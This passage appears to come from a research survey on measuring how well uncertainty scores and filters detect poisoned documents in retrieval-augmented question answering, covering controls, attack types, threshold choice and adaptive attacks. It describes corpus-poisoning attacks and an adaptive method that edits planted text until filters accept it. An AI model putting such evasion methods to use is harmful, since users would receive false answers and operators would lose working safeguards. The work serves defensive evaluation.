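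Wrong answers other than the attacker's target are common. Park and Lee added one conflicting passage to the five retrieved ones, using only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original five. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini kept its right answer 74.8% of the time, switched to the false claim 16.1% of the time and gave some other response 9.0% of the time. An attack success rate that counts only switches to the false claim would miss more than a third of the changed answers.

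The target answer also needs checking. Korn had one language model generate false answers and another look for any that were valid. This removed 229 questions and left 921, so about a fifth of the supposedly false answers were true or defensible. Without this filter, the study would have counted some right answers as successful attacks.

Refusals and hedged answers don't fit a yes-or-no label for correctness. Ten identical refusals have a semantic entropy of 0, so counting them as wrong lowers the AUROC of a consistency-based detector, and counting them as right raises it. Korn uses seven categories, including separate ones for hedging, for failing to answer and for right answers that point out the contradiction. How these answers are labelled matters most for the system in which copies of the model debate, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with clean documents.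 A study should report its results with refusals left out and state how many there were.

### The same question under different conditions

Different questions vary greatly in how uncertain a model is, so a comparison is more precise if it asks each question under every condition. Each condition also tests a different explanation for a change in the uncertainty score:

| Condition | Documents in the prompt | Explanation it can rule out |
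|---|---|---|
| No document | None | The model was already wrong or unsure |
| Honest | Five genuine passages | Any retrieved evidence has this effect |
| Irrelevant | Four genuine, one unrelated | Losing a genuine passage has this effect |
| Genuine update | Four genuine, one true newer report | Any text that contradicts the model's memory has this effect |
| Planted | Two to four genuine, one to three planted | The effect occurs only at one dose |

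If semantic entropy averages 0.90 without documents and 0.30 with either clean or planted ones, the drop of 0.60 under attack shows only that the prompt contained an answer. If it instead averages 0.30 with clean documents, 0.70 with one planted document and 0.10 with three, the score depends on whether the prompt contains the true answer as well as the false one.

The irrelevant passage can come from another question or from the same topic. Park and Lee compared adding a random passage with adding the next one in the retriever's ranking. On Natural Questions, the next-ranked passage did more harm than the random one in five of seven models. A passage on the same topic that lacks the answer is therefore the stricter control.

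The genuine-update control shows whether a detector responds to falsehood or only to change. If a detector flags 80% of planted corrections and 78% of genuine updates, it is nearly useless for finding false answers, but a study without genuine updates would report that it catches 80% of attacks.

Updates are harder to build than the other controls, because every question in the study has to concern a fact that changed after the model's training data ended. Each question also needs a date, so that the older passages aren't simply wrong. Park and Lee's OPEC passages show how this could work for a model whose data ended in late 2017:

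- In the honest condition, the question asks how many members OPEC had in May 2017, and the passages give the right answer, 14.
- In the planted condition, the question is the same, but a planted passage gives a false number.
- In the update condition, the question asks about June 2018, and one genuine newer passage gives the right answer, 15.

The date in the question differs between the last two conditions, which is a small flaw. The two inserted passages should otherwise match, including in length and style, because a trained detector could rely on differences in either. At least one genuine passage with the right answer should stay in the prompt at every dose.

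### Four kinds of attack

Researchers should choose attacks that are likely to affect uncertainty in different ways:

| Attack | What changes | Likely answer | Likely uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One passage states a false answer | Often still right | Rises if the model knows the answer |
| Correction-style | A passage calls the right answer outdated | The target answer | Falls |
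| Answer-preserving | A passage weakens the right answer without replacing it | Still right | Rises |
| Support-breaking | The model departs from the evidence | Unsupported | Could rise or fall |

Korn used the same false answer in the conflicting and correction-style passages for each question, so any difference between the passages' effects comes from the passage, not from how believable the answer is.

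To test answer-preserving attacks, researchers would have to write their own passages, since published document attacks try to change the answer. They could draft passages in several styles for a small set of development questions, choose the style that raises uncertainty without changing the answer, and keep it unchanged for the main test.

Support-breaking attacks don't have to plant anything in the documents. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) kept the documents fixed and searched for a rewording of the question that made the model depart from them. They required a language model to confirm that the original and reworded questions implied each other. They tested five open and five closed models, and report that faithfulness fell by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. This is a useful test because the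 answer is bad but the documents are clean, so a tampering detector should not raise an alarm.

Some of these failures are refusals, however, so the label for refusals matters here too. Two of the search methods push the model towards replying "Unable to answer" even though the documents contain the answer.

A study with only one of these attacks can't rank detectors in general. Semantic entropy would probably look good if every attack were a single conflicting passage and bad if every attack were a successful correction. Tests of defences already show such reversals. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measured 13 attacks against seven defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and 100 questions for each category of attack. InstructRAG relies on changes to the prompt, unlike the passage-by-passage RobustRAG. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

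| Defence | CorruptRAG-AK (gives a false answer) | JamInject (makes the system refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | 62% | 7% |
| RobustRAG | 26% | 53% |

RobustRAG is clearly better against the false answer and worse against the forced refusal. Averaging the two columns would give 34.5% and 39.5%, a small difference that hides that each defence fails against one attack.

The choice of attack can also change how whole systems rank. Korn restricted one analysis to questions that a system had answered correctly from clean documents and for which it had retrieved the planted text. An ordinary false passage succeeded at nearly the same rate in both systems, on 14.9% of these questions when the model controlled its own searches and 16.1% in the recursive system. A correction-style passage succeeded on 43.8% and 24.4%, respectively.

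### Results depend on the corpus, the system and the model

The poisoning benchmark covers five question sets, each with two expanded versions that add more texts with the correct answer. The expansions greatly reduced attack success on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
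| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The two versions of CorruptRAG look equally strong on the original collection, but one is more than three times as successful as the other on the medium expansion. Part of the decline in success comes from retrieval. For CorruptRAG-AK, the F1 for retrieving planted texts fell from 0.95 to 0.40 and then 0.17, so the planted texts were often missing from the model's input.

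The F1 of 0.95 also suggests that the benchmark planted about five texts per question, even for CorruptRAG, which its designers tested with one. With one planted text and five retrieved passages, F1 normally can't exceed 0.33. The benchmark's 88% for CorruptRAG is close to the 83% that Korn measured with a single planted text, but the prompts in the two tests were very different.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compares a collection of 67,941 security questions and answers with one of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The attack plants two documents and succeeds only if the retriever returns both for the chosen question but for fewer than 30% of harmless ones. None of the 25 attacks tested on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles succeeded. The retriever returned both documents for the chosen question every time, and the attacks failed only because it also returned them for nearly all harmless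 questions.

The same problem affects the study's main result, that adding keyword search to vector search defeats the attack. On the security collection, the retriever returned both planted documents in 38% of 50 attacks with vector search alone and in none with the combined search. When Thornton wrote documents to suit both kinds of search, the combined search returned them every time, and 20% to 44% of attacks met the full definition of success. With vector search alone, 6% of attacks met that definition, although the two tests used collections of different sizes. The 38% counts only retrieval, so it isn't comparable with these success rates. A detector study should therefore report separately whether the planted text reached the prompt and whether it changed the answer.

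Thornton also gave poisoned documents to five models and found attack success rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. Each model faced only 15 scenarios, so GPT-5.3 and GPT-4o (53.3%) differ by a single scenario. GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 differ by seven, which is harder to explain by chance.

The subject of the questions can matter more than the model. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested six models on 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments. The model read one document at a time, either a real web page or a text that a language model had written to mislead. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the medical evidence when the question was neutrally worded:

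| Document in the prompt | GPT-5, other treatments | GPT-5, COVID-19 | Llama-3 8B, other treatments | Llama-3 8B, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% | 81.6% | 90.8% |
| Helpful page | 98.7% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| Harmful page | 43.4% | 80.2% | 38.3% | 57.9% |
| Harmful page, rewritten by a model | 55.9% | 90.7% | 55.0% | 68.5% |
| False text, written from scratch | 2.6% | 31.1% | 0.4% | 19.2% |

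GPT-5 resisted harmful pages about COVID-19 much better than harmful pages about other treatments, possibly because its training emphasized well-known misinformation more. But the text written from scratch misled it most of the time on both topics. So a newer, larger model was not safe in this setting, where it saw no accurate document alongside the false one. Models stayed much more accurate when helpful evidence was also present.

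The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Their widths match those for 229 independent cases, but the 229 false texts about other treatments concern only 27 questions. Resampling whole questions, with all their documents and conditions, avoids this error.

### Equal samples and equal temperature

All the detectors in a comparison should score the same answer, and all the consistency-based ones should use the same set of samples. Otherwise, one detector may do better only because it was given an easier answer or more favorable samples. If researchers store ten samples, they can recompute each consistency-based score with three or five of them, and so compare perplexity, which needs one answer, with semantic entropy at several sample sizes without generating more text.

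Temperature, which controls how random the samples are, has to be equal too. The model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If the logits of two possible answers differ by 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.97 at 0.3. The entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.15, although the model and the documents are unchanged.

Some companies fix the temperature of their models. GPT-5-mini accepts only 1.0, and so did GPT-5.3 in Thornton's test, where the other four models ran at 0.3. That mismatch may have slightly affected the attack success rates, but it would have made a comparison of entropies meaningless. The simplest solution is to run every model at 1.0.

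Perplexity, TokenSAR, P(True) and probes cannot be used on closed models that return only text. Researchers could compute the missing probabilities with an open model, but those numbers would measure the open model's uncertainty. It is better to run two comparisons, one with every detector on open models and one with only the text-based detectors on all models. Averaging each detector's results over whichever models support it would mix differences between detectors with differences between models.

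### Checking the automatic judge

A study of this size needs a language model to label the answers, and errors by this judge affect every detector's result. If the errors are random, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and b is the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong. If both are 10%, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have an AUROC of 0.74. Non-random errors are worse because they can change how the detectors rank. A judge that tends to accept confidently worded falsehoods would favour the detectors that miss them.

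Amirshahi and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label all the answers and GPT-4o-mini label them again. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.90 for the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 for the others. These values are high, but two models can make the same mistake. Korn compared the judge with human labels on 384 responses and found 86.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.795. But the judge did very poorly in one category. When it labeled an answer as pointing out a contradiction, it was right only about 48.5% of the time.

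Researchers should check each label separately in every condition. They should give the judge of correctness the reference and target answers but not the retrieved documents, so that planted text can't influence it. The judge of support needs the documents but not the reference answer, because a true statement can still be unsupported.

### A plan for 500 questions

The following study would use three open models and one closed model. Its 12 conditions are the four controls, conflicting passages at three doses, correction-style passages at three doses, one answer-preserving passage, and one support-breaking rewording with honest documents.

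| Item | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions, if a fifth have unusable target answers | 500 / 0.8 | 625 |
| Planted passages to write | 500 × (3 + 3 + 1) | 3,500 |
| Prompts per model | 500 × 12 | 6,000 |
| Answers per model: one to score and ten samples | 6,000 × 11 | 66,000 |
| Answers from four models | 66,000 × 4 | 264,000 |
| Stated confidence, all models | 6,000 × 4 | 24,000 |
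| P(True), open models only | 6,000 × 3 | 18,000 |
| Answers to label | 6,000 × 4 | 24,000 |
| Labels for correctness and target answer | 24,000 × 2 | 48,000 |
| Labels for support, except where there are no documents | 5,500 × 4 | 22,000 |
| Answers for people to check, 25 per model and condition | 25 × 12 × 4 | 1,200 |

This comes to 306,000 model outputs and 70,000 automatic labels. The software records the number of planted passages, since the researchers choose the documents for each prompt. Choosing them this way leaves out the retriever, so the study would measure what happens once planted text reaches the model, not how often it gets there. The inserted passages always take the same positions, although Amirshahi and colleagues found that the order of a helpful and a harmful document made little difference to GPT-4.1.

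The researchers find rewordings using an open model outside the study, then give the same ones to every model being tested. This keeps the prompts the same across models but may weaken the support-breaking attack. The researchers use 100 questions to train probes, set weights and choose thresholds, and the other 400 only for testing. They keep all 12 versions of a question in the same group.

With 400 test questions, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way if 200 answers were right and 200 wrong. If an attack leaves only 20 right answers, the margin grows to about 0.09. For strong attacks, researchers should therefore also compare the wrong answers with right answers from other conditions.

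The hardest of these comparisons is between wrong answers produced by one planted correction and right answers produced by one genuine update. In both cases, the prompt contains four older passages and one newer one, and the model has changed its answer to match the newer one. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the detector can't distinguish planted corrections from genuine updates, however well it performs on the other attacks.

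## Thresholds, metrics and adaptive attackers

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so it can have a respectable AUROC and still miss every attack. This happened to a perplexity filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested on passages from PoisonedRAG.

### A filter that caught none of the planted passages

The filter screens retrieved passages before the language model reads them. It uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compute each passage's perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is to predict. It then removes the passages with the highest perplexity, because an attacker's text may read unnaturally. Its results don't show how well answer perplexity or semantic entropy would work, since it scores documents rather than answers. But any detector that raises an alarm based on a score needs a threshold, so the same problems can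 arise.

Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean passages, so the filter should remove about 1% of them. They used the attack authors' own passages for Natural Questions and generated the other planted texts from templates based on the attack:

| Planted text | Missed | Clean passages removed | Missed if the filter may remove 5% of clean passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, as the attack inserts it | 100% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
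| Natural Questions, without the target question | 100% | 0.5% | 86.6% |
| Medical | 6.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Financial | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Legal | 55.1% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

The AUROC was 0.773 in the first row and 0.729 in the second, even though the filter caught no planted passages. Suppose, for example, that every planted passage has a higher perplexity than exactly 77% of the clean ones. The AUROC is then 0.77, but no planted passage is among the 1% with the highest perplexity, so the filter removes none.

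On the medical collection, the AUROC was 0.993. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that perplexity can detect the text from their templates but not the attack's original text, which was written with GPT-4. But the financial passages also came from templates and the filter missed all of them, so the clean documents in a collection must matter too.

Other tests of perplexity filters also found them weak. In Zou and colleagues' test, catching most of the planted texts meant flagging a large share of the clean ones. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked GraphRAG, a system that retrieves from a network of entities and relations built from its documents. When GPT-4o wrote the planted text, perplexity had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. When a Llama model wrote it, the AUC was 0.68, and catching 80% of the planted text meant flagging 60% of the clean text. Both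 papers list cl100k_base as the model that computed perplexity, but it is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it's unclear which model produced the scores.

Liang and colleagues also tested a check that generated three answers to each question from the same documents and had a language model judge whether their reasoning agreed. It would have stopped roughly 10% of successful attacks on geographical and medical questions, and it was ineffective on cyber-security questions. This was a weak version of a consistency-based detector, because three answers generated at a temperature of 0.3 are unlikely to differ much. Still, most successful attacks produced consistent reasoning, which fits the pattern of false confidence.

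### Shortcuts in the planted text

A high AUROC can also come from an accident in how researchers built the planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym propose two numbers that anyone can compute before running a detector:

- Containment is the share of planted texts that include the target question word for word.
- Length overlap is the share of planted texts whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents.

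PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, and clean passages rarely repeat a user's question exactly. A detector that checked only for the question caught every planted passage on Natural Questions and removed 2.5% of the clean ones. In the medical collection, the planted passages were also so much shorter than the clean ones that word count alone separated the two groups perfectly.

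RAGuard, a published filter, depended heavily on the passage repeating the question. It compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and measures how similar the passage is to the question. On the original Natural Questions passages, it had an AUROC of 0.953 and missed 19.1%. After Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from each passage and changed nothing else, the AUROC fell to 0.758 and the filter missed 76.3%. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages, so an attacker would lose little by leaving the question out. The collection held only about 24,000 documents, and that share would probably be lower in one with millions.

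Of the 21 published evaluations in the survey, eight verifiably used planted text that contained the question. Another five used planted text that could be recognized by its length or repeated fragments, and six gave too little detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-alarm rate at the threshold they used.

The two numbers are more useful for identifying an easy benchmark than for predicting how well a particular detector will perform. They predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and detector. The experiments also used only 40 test questions per condition and one retriever.

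### When a new threshold helps

A detector can fail because its threshold is in the wrong place or because its score no longer contains useful information. Kumar and Sahaym call these calibration collapse and signal collapse. Their trained classifier showed both. It missed nearly everything on the medical texts padded with shuffled words, but its AUROC there was still 0.953, and a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms would have reduced the misses to 32.1%. When they padded the texts and also removed the target question, the AUROC fell to 0.503, and no threshold could help.

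The 5% threshold depends only on clean documents, so an operator could have set it before any attack. The original threshold removed none of the clean passages, so an operator could have lowered it considerably. Choosing a threshold based on an acceptable false-alarm rate would have avoided much of the failure.

Fluent padding had a similar effect on the perplexity filter. When Kumar and Sahaym added clean sentences to the medical texts, the filter missed 36.1% of the texts, although its AUROC was 0.981. It missed none when they shuffled the words of the added sentences. The filter had failed because the unshuffled sentences were easy to predict, which lowered the average perplexity. Extra words in an answer can hide an uncertain name in the same way.

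Uncertainty scores can fail in two ways. If retrieval lowers every score equally, a new threshold is enough to correct the detector. The second failure is signal collapse, in which the sampled answers are unanimous but false, so their semantic entropy is 0 and no threshold can separate them from unanimous correct answers.

### Moving a threshold to other questions

Even without an attack, a threshold chosen on one set of questions may not work on another. Bakman and colleagues, who also tested the instruction to sound confident, measured this for 19 uncertainty scores. They chose each threshold on 500 calibration questions to reach a target recall, meaning the share of wrong answers that the detector should catch. They then measured the recall r_i that the threshold achieved on 1,000 test questions and compared it with the target r*_i:

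average recall error = (1/n) × Σ |r*_i − r_i|

The n targets run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. If an operator aims for a recall of 0.80 and gets 0.60, the error for that target is 0.20. The table gives the averages for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, without retrieved documents:

| Score | Calibrated on TriviaQA | Calibrated on Natural Questions | Calibrated on mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
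| Mean log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Semantic entropy and P(True) were equally accurate when calibrated on questions from TriviaQA. When calibrated on mathematics questions, semantic entropy missed its target by 7 points on average and P(True) by more than 25. The study also tested GPT-4o-mini. Across both models, only semantic entropy, MARS and two versions of eccentricity kept the error below 0.10 in every setting. Small differences mean little, because some scores did slightly better when calibrated on the other trivia set than on TriviaQA.

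Average recall error measures only whether a threshold keeps the recall set in calibration, so a bad detector can still have a low error. If a detector gave every answer a random score, a threshold that caught 80% of wrong answers in calibration would also catch about 80% in testing. The error would be close to 0, but the detector would also flag about 80% of the right answers. A study therefore has to report false alarms as well.

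Poisoning can cause a larger shift than a change of subject. If an attack pushed the score of every false answer below every threshold, recall would be 0 for all targets and average recall error would be 0.5. More clean calibration questions wouldn't help, because none would resemble the attack.

Stated confidence missed its target by 17 points even when the calibration and test questions came from the same set. One likely reason is that models state only a few different numbers, so many recall targets cannot be met. Semantic entropy computed by counting has a similar limit. With five samples, it has only seven possible values, the lowest two being 0 and 0.50, and every threshold between those two raises the same alarms. If 70% of the right answers are unanimous, the operator has to accept a false-alarm rate of 30% or move the threshold above 0.50, where the detector no longer flags answers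 on which only one sample in five disagrees.

Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting how many distinct values a score takes. They also found that three rules for setting the threshold made identical decisions in 12 of 26 conditions, mainly because their classifier's scores bunched near 0 and 1.

### How pooled results hide an attack

In an invented example, a retrieval system answers 10,000 questions, of which 500 are under attack. The attack succeeds on 450 of them, and the system makes ordinary mistakes on 2,850 of the other 9,500.

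| Type of error | Wrong answers | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,850 | 1,710 | 60% |
| Caused by the attack | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Pooled | 3,300 | 1,728 | 52% |

In 432 of the 450 successful attacks, the user gets a false answer without a warning, even though the pooled recall of 52% looks only slightly worse than the detector's normal performance.

Pooled AUROC hides the failure in the same way. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.86 for ordinary errors and 0.37, which is worse than chance, for errors caused by the attack, both measured against the same right answers. The pooled AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of wrong answers of each kind. If one in seven wrong answers comes from the attack, the pooled AUROC is 0.79.

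The pooled figure also depends on how many attacks the researchers include. If half of the 10,000 questions were under attack and all the other rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 900 of 1,500 ordinary errors and 180 of 4,500 errors caused by the attack, so its pooled recall would fall to 18%.

### What a study should report

A study can avoid most of these problems by reporting a few figures in addition to AUROC. The table continues the invented example and assumes that the researchers have recorded the labels and conditions described earlier:

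| Figure to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold, fixed on clean development questions | 0.55 |
| False alarms on right answers from honest documents | 665 of 6,650 (10%) |
| Recall on successful attacks | 18 of 450 (4%; 95% interval 2.5% to 6.2%) |
| Recall on conflicting passages | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Recall on planted corrections | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Difference from another detector | Paired 95% interval |
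| Extra work per answer | Ten more samples, plus comparisons of meaning |

Researchers should fix the threshold before they look at any poisoned test cases, because choosing it afterwards uses information that an operator wouldn't have. They should also report the measured false-alarm rate as well as the target. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, DRS, a filter that looks for unusual document vectors, was set to remove 1% of clean passages but removed 10.3%.

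Small calibration sets are one cause of such gaps. With 200 clean documents, a threshold at the 99th percentile sits at about the second-highest score. If the documents are independent, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.1% to 2.8%, or about 10 to 280 false alarms a day for a system that answers 10,000 questions daily.

To compare two detectors fairly, researchers should set them to the same false-alarm rate and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them. Suppose detector A catches 60 of 100 successful attacks and detector B catches 50. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so their confidence intervals overlap. But if A catches everything that B catches plus ten more, the interval for the difference is about 4 to 16 points, and A is clearly better. If A catches 35 attacks that B misses, and B catches 25 that A misses, the interval is about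 −5 to 25 points, and A's lead could be due to chance.

Kumar and Sahaym use a paired bootstrap to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two detectors. They draw a new sample of questions from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and compute the difference on that sample. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. Whenever they draw a question, they include all its runs and both detectors' scores. Their five runs with different random seeds retrieved almost the same documents, so basing the intervals on variation between runs would have made the results look far too certain.

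Running times can differ by a factor of several hundred. On an ordinary desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured 19 milliseconds per question for RAGDefender, 503 for the perplexity filter and 7,258 for a method that checks pairs of documents for contradictions. For 10,000 questions, that is about 3 minutes, 1.4 hours and 20 hours. A semantic entropy detector that samples ten answers per question would have to generate 100,000 additional answers for the same questions before comparing their meanings.

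### What an adaptive attacker knows and can spend

All these figures come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can change the planted text until it no longer triggers the detector. Kumar and Sahaym cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for the principle that a defence tested without such adaptive attacks does not count as a defence.

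An adaptive test has to specify what the attacker knows. Kumar and Sahaym follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, as do Zou and colleagues. The principle holds that a system shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret. For an uncertainty detector, this means assuming that the attacker knows the score, the number of samples and the threshold. The random seed for the samples can stay secret, because the operator can change it for every answer.

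The test also needs a budget. These are four plausible attackers for an uncertainty detector:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | The question and the correct answer | One to five planted texts |
| Practises on a copy | The detector's method and a similar open model | Several hours of computing per question |
| Queries the real system | The answer and whether a warning appears | A fixed number of attempts |
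| Has full access | The model's weights, the other documents and the threshold | As much computing as the study can afford |

A visible warning helps an attacker who queries the real system, because each attempt shows whether the poisoned text got past the detector. But each new version of the text has to enter the collection before the system can retrieve it, which may take days. Testing on a copy of the system is faster, and many attackers would probably start there.

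### Meeting every condition at once

An adaptive attack on an uncertainty detector succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted text, the system then gives the target answer, and that answer's score U stays below the threshold τ.

success rate = share of questions with (text retrieved) and (target answer given) and (U < τ)

Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions. The retriever returns the planted text for 80 of them, the system gives the target answer to 60 of those 80, and 45 of those 60 answers score below the detector's threshold. The attack's success rate is 45%. A study would instead report 75% if it measured only how often target answers got past the detector, or 60% if it measured only how often the system gave the target answer.

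Detection and retrieval rates can be misleading when reported separately. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical texts and removed the target question, their classifier missed every planted text that reached it. But the retriever returned only 18% of the edited texts, so at most 18% could have affected an answer.

Their main adaptive attack did better. It began with genuine Natural Questions passages and changed the key fact in each. It then replaced words and checked whether the classifier accepted the result, using up to 500 queries and 60 rounds of changes per document. They designed the attack against their own classifier and then gave the same texts to the other filters:

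| Filter | Planted text missed, before → after | Clean passages removed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Their classifier | 3.0% → 97.7% | 1.0% → 1.8% |
| RAGuard | 16.2% → 89.7% | 11.9% → 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% → 36.8% | 4.0% → 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% → 6.9% | 19.8% → 48.7% |

The retriever returned 87% of the adaptive texts, compared with 99% of the originals, so about 85% of the adaptive texts both reached the classifier and got past it. Kumar and Sahaym checked that each text still contained the false claim, but they didn't test whether a language model would repeat it.

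When an attack makes the model give the target answer, that answer often has a low uncertainty score too, so a strong answer attack may need little tuning to evade an uncertainty detector. Kumar and Sahaym's results can't show whether this is true, because all the filters in the table score documents before the model answers.

### A robust detector or a weak attack

An adaptive attack may fail because the detector is strong or because the attack was badly designed. TrustRAG missed only 6.9% of the adaptive texts, the lowest rate in the table, but it also removed almost half of the clean passages. The attack was designed against a different filter, so 6.9% is only a lower bound on what an attacker who targeted TrustRAG directly could achieve.

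Researchers can run several checks before they call a detector robust:

- Turn the detector off. If the attack rarely produces the target answer even then, its failure reveals little about the detector.
- Increase the budget. If the success rate is still rising after 500 queries, the study stopped too early.
- Try texts designed against other detectors. If they work better than the texts designed for this one, the search for the latter was poor.
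- Raise the target answer's probability directly. If semantic entropy stays high even when nearly every sample should agree, the score or the clustering may contain a bug.
- Measure false alarms again at the same threshold, because a detector that flags nearly everything will stop any attack.

A faulty implementation can also make a detector look strong. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported that DRS missed almost none of the planted medical texts. But they had fitted DRS on 199 documents, too few for 384-dimensional vectors, and it also removed 94.5% of the clean passages. After they corrected the fit, DRS removed 3.5% of the clean passages and missed 70% of the planted ones.
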